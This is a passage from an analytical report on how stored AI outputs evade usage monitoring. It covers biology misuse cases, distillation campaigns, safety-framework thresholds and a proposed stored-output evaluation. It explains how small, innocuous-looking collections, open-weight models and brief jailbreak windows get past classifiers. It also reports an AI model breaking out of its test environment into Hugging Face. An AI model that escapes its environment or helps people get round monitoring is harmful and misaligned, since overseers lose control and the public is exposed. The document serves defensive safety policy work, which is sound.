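The boiler guide took 5,150 exchanges, less than 0.004% of the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Anthropic lists the hallmarks of a distillation attack as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training a model. Collecting a harmful store of outputs could involve little volume, because a person needs far fewer answers than a model needs training examples. A store containing only one software flaw might come from a single long session.

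A small collection could still attract attention through its content. Someone collecting answers about weapons has to ask about weapons, and a classifier that blocks such questions doesn't have to see a thousand of them first. Documented cases suggest that companies can notice collections of this size. Google noticed the thousands of repetitive prompts that the North Korean group APT45 sent about software flaws, and OpenAI noticed influence operators who asked for comments in batches. But these are only the cases that companies caught, so they can't show what share of small collections goes unnoticed.

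Small stores of outputs are therefore most likely to go unnoticed when the questions are few and each has a plausible innocent purpose. Biology has many such questions, and Anthropic's September report describes in unusual detail how its investigators dealt with them.

### What investigators inferred in five biology cases

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and resist immunity. Such work can help researchers develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but investigators looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't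 offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The investigators inferred that the research had gone beyond a proposal because later documents described modified viruses.

The avian influenza case is closer in size to a small store of prepared outputs. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Labels in the genetic data the researcher shared suggested that the researcher's group had physical samples of the virus. The researcher used two weaker models because Anthropic's stronger ones block this subject. Investigators judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with analysis and study design, and that the uplift was limited.

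In the third case, speed mattered more than volume. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour, so even a ban on the same day could have come after it was finished. The classifiers did not block the drafting, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days, so one document was a tiny part of its traffic.

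The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and a program for designing new ones, mainly for medicines. People can still consult the atlas after they lose access to Claude. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it targets known weapons that novices might try to copy. Anthropic banned the accounts because the researchers were using Claude from unsupported regions.

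Investigators could infer from the content of these exchanges which institution was involved, how far the work had advanced, whether the researchers probably had samples, and how much the model had helped. They could not establish intent, and Anthropic says it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

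Compiled use could leave investigators with less evidence. In all five cases, the people asking Claude for help seem to have been working on the projects themselves, and they revealed a good deal about their work. An expert who prepares a general guide for somebody else may have no laboratory data to upload and no failed experiment to describe. The provider would see the expert's questions and perhaps a purpose, but its records would not include the end user's equipment, location or progress.

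### What monitoring costs other users

To investigate this way, a provider has to keep people's conversations and sometimes read them. Some customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store what they send. A law firm or hospital has good reasons to want this, but the chikungunya platform also used one of these services. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires at least some retention. How long providers should keep these records is a question for their safety frameworks.

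Investigators may also see private information from people who never chose to use the provider's model. When Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent their own customers' conversations to Claude, the conversations included names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords. One file contained footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic had no agreement with these people, but it needed to examine the traffic to understand the campaigns.

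Anthropic's classifier for attempts to extract reasoning sometimes blocks honest customers, though it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and mistakes were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic can charge for a legitimate request even when it blocks the reply, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out. Anthropic also loses revenue, and says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

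Banning a whole network of accounts can cause more harm than blocking a request. In November, OpenAI reported banning thousands or tens of thousands of linked accounts in some weeks. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the announcement, warns that exposing one account can get the accounts connected to it banned. Linking accounts is the best way to find collection spread across many accounts, but customers of the same reseller may be strangers, and some may not know what the others are doing.

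Legitimate work can look like preparation for compiled use. A company might generate answers for its help pages overnight, and a university might have a model label 50,000 documents. Safety evaluations are especially hard to distinguish from such preparation, because an evaluator who runs the 3,773 questions in the FUSE bank sends thousands of similar prompts, hundreds of them about specific hazards, and saves every answer. A provider can make exceptions for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, though this favours established institutions over independent researchers.

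### Models that leave no logs

Usage monitoring depends on a provider running the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and generate outputs privately. The developer has no record of the questions and can't ban anybody or repair a safeguard in copies that people already have. The US agencies' advisory lists GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, among the models Moonshot used. If Moonshot ran it on its own computers, OpenAI would have had no logs of that part of the campaign.

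People can also combine the two kinds of model. One person in China used Claude to build software for choosing radar and air-defence targets, and connected the software to another model on an internal network. Anthropic could see the work that went through Claude but had no comparable view of what the other model produced.

Spreading work across several companies' models has a similar but weaker effect, since each company sees only its own part. The agencies therefore advise providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they observe, which could reveal a collection that looks small to each of them. Doing so would also spread customers' information more widely, and it would still miss anything generated on private hardware.

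Distillation campaigns could cause usage monitoring to miss more answers prepared in advance. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a model trained on another model's outputs can help people reach dangerous capabilities in biology or cyberattacks, even if those outputs contain little about either subject. A model trained on Claude's outputs does not inherit Claude's safeguards. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can use it to generate and store answers without a provider monitoring them. Usage monitoring therefore offers little protection against stored answers that an open-weight model could also have supplied. Evaluators could estimate how many answers open-weight models could supply by giving the same questions to the best of them and to the model under test.

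## How safety frameworks could account for stored outputs

Monitoring can show a provider what people are collecting, but the provider's safety framework has to specify how much collecting is acceptable and what to do about answers people already have. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union.

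### Who counts as a user

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current in December (Anthropic, 2026). A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to get and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. This definition doesn't depend on how the help arrives, so help from saved answers counts as much as help from a conversation.

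Anthropic recommends that developers whose models cross that threshold show that the model does not greatly raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by individuals or small groups "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". This wording leaves a gap, because someone who gets a file of answers from a friend has neither used the product nor stolen the weights. Anthropic may intend the friend's usage to count, but "their usage" refers to usage by the people who cause the catastrophe. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding people who receive outputs from a user.

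Anthropic also wants safeguards that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking", which means using prompts to get a model past them. This is a sensible standard for live use, because a jailbreak that works for one afternoon is little help to somebody who needs the model next month. But an afternoon may be long enough for somebody to generate and store the outputs they will need later.

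In a 2025 revision of its policy, Anthropic said its concern about the less advanced weapons was that many users might get access to unguarded models, most likely through a jailbreak that works on almost any question. If the outputs are stored, one person's jailbreak could supply just as many people. Until October 2024, the policy came closer to addressing bulk collection, because its security standard for less capable models included a commitment to protect against distillation. Anthropic dropped that commitment because those models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds, but noted that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones.

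In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The novices don't have to use the model themselves. One way to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is for a model with suitable tools to write working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. That definition fits stored outputs well because it depends on what the model can produce, not on who later runs the exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies GPT-6 Astra as the first model at this level.

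| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Does help from a saved file count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team "using the model" | The best models of 2023 | Only if reading saved outputs counts as using the model |
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Yes |
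| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | No particular person | Not stated | Yes, for finished exploits |
| Google DeepMind, as Shah and colleagues describe it | An actor who gains access to the model | Existing tools | Only if receiving outputs counts as access |

OpenAI's fixed baseline has the advantage of counting the help that novices get from published model outputs. If evaluators always use the current internet as the baseline instead, each published store of outputs makes the next model look safer. Suppose that 10% of novices could do some task with the tools of 2021. In 2025, somebody publishes a store of a model's answers, and the rate rises to 20%. A model released in 2026 raises it to 25%. That is an increase of 15 percentage points over 2021, but only five over the current internet, which now includes the store.

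OpenAI may soon change these definitions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. The new version could keep the fixed baseline and state that help counts even if the person helped has no account.

### How hard evaluators have to try

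Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation, including a figure of 1% of compute. In 2024, Anthropic replaced such figures with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because specific methods can become outdated. The current version, rewritten in February 2026, sets no fixed budget. In it, Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to describe its evaluations in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The European Union's code of practice also asks evaluators to match potential misusers in elicitation.

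Matching an adversary is a better standard than a percentage because the standard rises as adversaries become more capable. But evaluators must still choose which adversary to match, and may picture someone who talks to the model for an evening instead of someone with three months to prepare outputs.

Evaluations can also leave out the techniques that a preparer would use. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods such as best-of-N, which means generating several answers and keeping the best one (Anthropic, 2026). It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. For stored outputs, the omission matters more than it might seem, because a preparer's work is mostly keeping the best of several answers.

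A safety framework could account for stored outputs by having evaluators state the most preparation they considered, measured in answers generated and hours of expert checking, and explain why a real adversary would not do more.

### What withdrawing a model leaves behind

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

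For those 19 days, customers could not ask the models anything new, but they kept everything the models had already written. A company that had used one of the models to write a program in May could still run that program throughout June. The order could end access on a particular date because access goes through Anthropic. Nobody has a list of where customers saved their outputs, and Anthropic couldn't have deleted those copies even with such a list.

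The same applies when a developer repairs a filter or bans an account. If a safeguard fails for *t* days and the answers stay useful for another *L* days, then

time in which a live user can exploit the failure = t

time in which someone can use answers saved during it = up to t + L

Suppose a filter fails for three days and the answers it lets through stay useful for two years. Someone who relies on live access has three days to use the answers, while someone who saves them has 733. If the developer responded twice as fast, the first period would halve, but the second would shrink by only 0.2%. A fast response is still valuable because it limits how many answers people can save, but it does very little to limit how long they can use them.

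A safety argument that relies on patching or recalling a model, or banning users, needs an estimate of what people could save before the developer acts and how long it would stay useful. Information about a software flaw becomes less useful once the flaw is fixed, but most facts about chemistry don't expire, so a developer can't rely on correcting a mistake after release if the model has revealed them.

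Some failures last much longer than three days. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on these chats. Switching the classifiers on could affect only later chats. The 133 million figure includes every conversation, so it is not evidence that any contractor asked for or saved something dangerous.

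Anthropic's policy requires Risk Reports to cover noteworthy lapses in safeguards, including temporary ones, and their implications for the overall level of risk. Anthropic could account for stored outputs there by estimating what people might have collected during a lapse as well as what they might do after it. OpenAI could make the same estimates when it investigates and reports critical safety incidents, a process covered in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

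Such an estimate requires records of old conversations. If a provider deletes them after 30 days and then discovers an eleven-month lapse, it can examine only about the last 9% of that period. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

A provider could keep only the conversations that a classifier has flagged, for as long as the answers would stay useful, and delete the rest quickly. This protects most customers' privacy, but the provider would also delete any harmful conversations the classifier missed. It could reduce that problem by keeping all conversations for as long as it usually takes to discover a failed safeguard, with strict limits on who may read them. Customers with confidential work would then have less privacy, and a framework should state the retention period so that outsiders can judge whether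 that loss is justified.

### A stored-output test

Evaluators would have to build a store of a model's outputs to find out how much of the model's help it preserves, because better definitions alone would not show this. The stored-output test below is a proposal, not an established method. It scores answers to questions, so it would be quicker and cheaper than a four-group trial of practical work.

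1. Evaluators choose a task and fix a generation budget, which covers the number of model answers, the preparer's hours and the number of days.
2. A separate team collects the test questions, preferably from records of what people doing the task have really asked. The preparer gets a description of the task but never sees the questions.
3. The preparer generates answers, checks them and files them.
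4. Evaluators freeze the store, so that nobody can add or correct an entry.
5. A person, or a simple search tool, answers the test questions from the store with no model running.
6. Other people answer the same questions, some with live access to the model and the internet, and some with the internet alone.

Hiding the questions from the preparer matters most. A preparer who had seen them could write an entry for each one, and the store would then have 100% coverage regardless of the model's abilities.

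Suppose a bicycle workshop recorded 200 questions from its customers last summer. A mechanic who has not seen them is allowed 40 hours of work and 2,000 answers from a model. The mechanic spends six hours listing 400 likely questions, has the model answer each one five times, and checks one answer a minute, which takes about 33 hours. Three months later, evaluators type the customers' questions into a keyword search of the stored answers, which returns the best match or nothing. The results below are invented.

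| What the search returned | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The right entry, with a correct answer | 120 | 60% |
| The right entry, with an answer that was always wrong | 12 | 6% |
| The right entry, with an answer that has gone out of date | 3 | 1.5% |
| A wrong entry, although the store had a right one | 15 | 7.5% |
| A wrong entry, because the store had no right one | 15 | 7.5% |
| Nothing, because the store had no right entry | 35 | 17.5% |

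The store has a relevant entry for 150 of the 200 questions (75% coverage), but only 60% of the questions get a correct answer. The search returned 165 answers, of which 45 were wrong. In 30 of those 45 cases, the search picked an entry that didn't fit the question. The mechanic might fix 15 of those 30 by writing a better index, without any more help from the model. The store had no right entry for the other 15.

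Now suppose that novices with only the internet answer 45% of the questions correctly, and novices who also have the live model answer 70%. The share of the live model's advantage that the store retains is

R = (S − I) / (L − I) = (60 − 45) / (70 − 45) = 0.6

where S, I and L are the scores with the store, the internet and the live model. R becomes unreliable when the live model barely beats the internet, because the denominator is then close to zero. Evaluators should always publish the three scores next to it.

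These averages don't show which questions each source can answer. The store gives correct answers to 120 questions and the internet to 90. If 60 questions are in both groups, someone with both sources could get up to 150 right, or 75%, which is more than the novices with the live model got. The real figure would be lower, because they would sometimes trust the wrong source when the two disagreed. Since a real end user would probably have the internet too, evaluators should also test the two together.

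With these counts, the 15-point difference between the store and the internet has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 24 points, before allowing for differences between people. Two hundred questions are therefore enough to show that the store helps, but not to measure precisely how much.

A developer that runs the test should report at least the following.

| Item | Definition | Bicycle example |
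|---|---|---|
| Budget | Answers generated and hours of preparation | 2,000 answers, 40 hours |
| Coverage | Share of questions for which the store has a relevant entry | 75% |
| Error rate | Share of returned answers that are wrong | 27% |
| Staleness | Share of the retrieved answers that were correct when saved but are now wrong | 2.4% after three months |
| End-user skill | Who or what searched the store | Keyword search, with no knowledge of bicycles |

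The end user's skill can raise or lower the result. A hobbyist might notice that an entry about rim brakes does not fit a bicycle with disc brakes, even though the keyword search would return it. A complete beginner might find nothing because they don't know the name of the broken part. If the budget allows only one kind of user, evaluators should choose the kind that the developer's threshold describes, such as OpenAI's novice with a basic relevant background.

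Evaluators can also save and score a copy of the store after the mechanic's first 200 answers to see how fast the results improve. If the score rises only from 55% to 60% with ten times as many answers, the store is probably near its limit. If it rises from 20% to 60%, the store might do much better with a larger budget, so its developer should hesitate to call the score reassuring.

The test does not properly measure how well a store of answers covers tasks in which each question depends on the result of the last. Separate questions are a fair test of a bicycle workshop's store because customers ask about one problem at a time. For a long procedure, evaluators would have to use whole sequences of questions and count how often the store has answers to every question in a sequence.

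### Whether the test is worth running

The main expense of the test is the time of the experts who check the model's answers, and people qualified to do this for dangerous subjects are scarce. An organisation that already runs uplift studies has one group using the live model and another using the internet, so it would need to add only a group using the stored outputs. OpenAI plans to check its quick, automated evaluations with periodic deeper ones, and Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports separately from its releases, so both companies could fit a test that takes several weeks into their schedules.

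In some cases the test would duplicate existing work. If evaluators have given a model without safeguards many attempts at the right questions and used a reliable checker, they already know which answers a preparer could get. The stored-output test would then measure only how well the preparer foresaw the questions and whether an end user could find and apply the answers. For a single software flaw, there is almost nothing to foresee or find. A test of stored exploits also could not raise Astra's classification, because Astra is already at OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity.

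Published cases of misuse are a poor guide to what someone could store from the strongest models, so the lack of measured severe harm does not settle whether developers should prepare for this danger. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic notes that none of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, except for one distillation campaign. The safeguards on those models may work, or the misuse may be harder to find.

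These objections justify running the test selectively. It is worth the trouble when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The developer's safety claim depends on people doing badly with the live model, or on safeguards that act while somebody is using it.
2. The model does much better alone than people do with it, or improves a lot with repeated attempts and a quick way to check them.
3. The answers would stay useful for longer than the developer would take to notice a problem and respond.
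4. A high score would change a decision.

The molecular biology questions that Zhang and colleagues used meet the second condition, because models alone scored far higher than novices who used them. Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos 5.1 has not crossed the threshold for novel weapons meets the first, because it relies mostly on weaknesses that red-teamers saw in live sessions. It is less clear whether the claim meets the second, because an expert could remove badly calibrated advice from a store of outputs but could not collect expert-level ideas that the model never produced. The threshold for known weapons fails the fourth condition if the only question is how to classify the model, because Anthropic already accepts that the model may have crossed it. A test might still change a decision about how fast the safeguards have to respond.

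Evaluators should begin with harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones in structure, for example in how predictable they are and how easily someone can check an answer. If a store of outputs for these questions retains a tenth of the live model's advantage, building a dangerous version would be hard to justify. If it retains more than half, the developer could assume that a dangerous store would do about as well, and strengthen its safeguards without building one. The exact cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but the case for moving on to a hazardous subject is strongest when the result falls between them.

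### Handling a hazardous store

If evaluators build a store of outputs on a dangerous subject, they can limit the harm from a leak by giving different parts of the subject to different checkers, so that nobody has the whole collection. They can also adopt rules meant to protect model weights. Anthropic, for example, planned to give employees only temporary access to its weights, and to require a stated reason and another employee's approval.

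The store should also be on a computer that no model under test can reach. Constantin reports that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring it because the company had underestimated what it could do. Evaluators therefore can't safely assume that a model will stay inside its test environment.

Evaluators should delete the stored entries once a second team has confirmed the scores. This is a serious loss for science, because nobody could then recheck the result, and a later team would have to build a new store to repeat the test. However, a harmless version of the test can remain public so that other researchers can check the method.

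Evaluators should also keep sample entries out of their reports. Anthropic may remove exploitable information from the public version of a Risk Report if it discloses the removal, but at least 200 employees receive the full version. When outside experts review a report, Anthropic intends to withhold only what the law or its legal rights require, and not to cut material merely to reduce the risk of a leak. This openness helps reviewers check Anthropic's reasoning, but it would also expose any dangerous answers in the report to more people. Reviewers can judge most of the argument from scores, budgets and error rates, and any who need to see entries could read a few at the evaluators' premises.

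Records of live evaluations need similar care, because somebody who stole enough of them could sort out the good answers afterwards.

### Controls on what people do with the answers

Careful handling protects only the stores that evaluators make. Once other people have a store, society has to rely on controls at later steps. A company that makes DNA to order can check its customers' orders, a software maker can repair a flaw, and a social media platform can remove a network of fake accounts. These controls work the same way whether someone learned what to do from a company's model, an open-weight model, a saved file or a textbook.

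Both companies' frameworks already include some support for such controls. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most concerning routes to harm, draft policies for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers. OpenAI lists contributing to pandemic preparedness and better cyber defence among its measures. Both companies can contribute, but governments and other businesses have to do much of the work.

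Suppose refusals and bans stop 90% of attempts at some harmful task, and later controls stop 80% of the rest. If the two work independently, 2% of live attempts succeed. People who already have the answers no longer face the refusals and bans, so 20% of their attempts succeed. Improving the refusals and bans from 90% to 99% would cut the success rate of live attempts to 0.2% and leave the rate with stored answers at 20%, although fewer people would get the answers in the first place. Improving the later controls from 80% to 90% would halve both rates.

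These controls also have weaknesses. Checks on orders delay honest customers, and a control can work much more slowly than the model produces outputs. For instance, open-source maintainers have fixed only a small share of the software flaws that Anthropic has reported to them. Some harms also lack a later step at which a control could easily stop them. A platform can limit how far a misleading article spreads, but it can't intercept the article after people have read it.

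A developer can change a filter much faster than an industry can change its software or ordering rules. If a test shows that a model could produce a dangerous store of outputs, the developer may have to restrict the model until the industry has made its changes. Anthropic and OpenAI are doing something similar with the cryptographic weaknesses by keeping their methods secret while they and others move to new standards.
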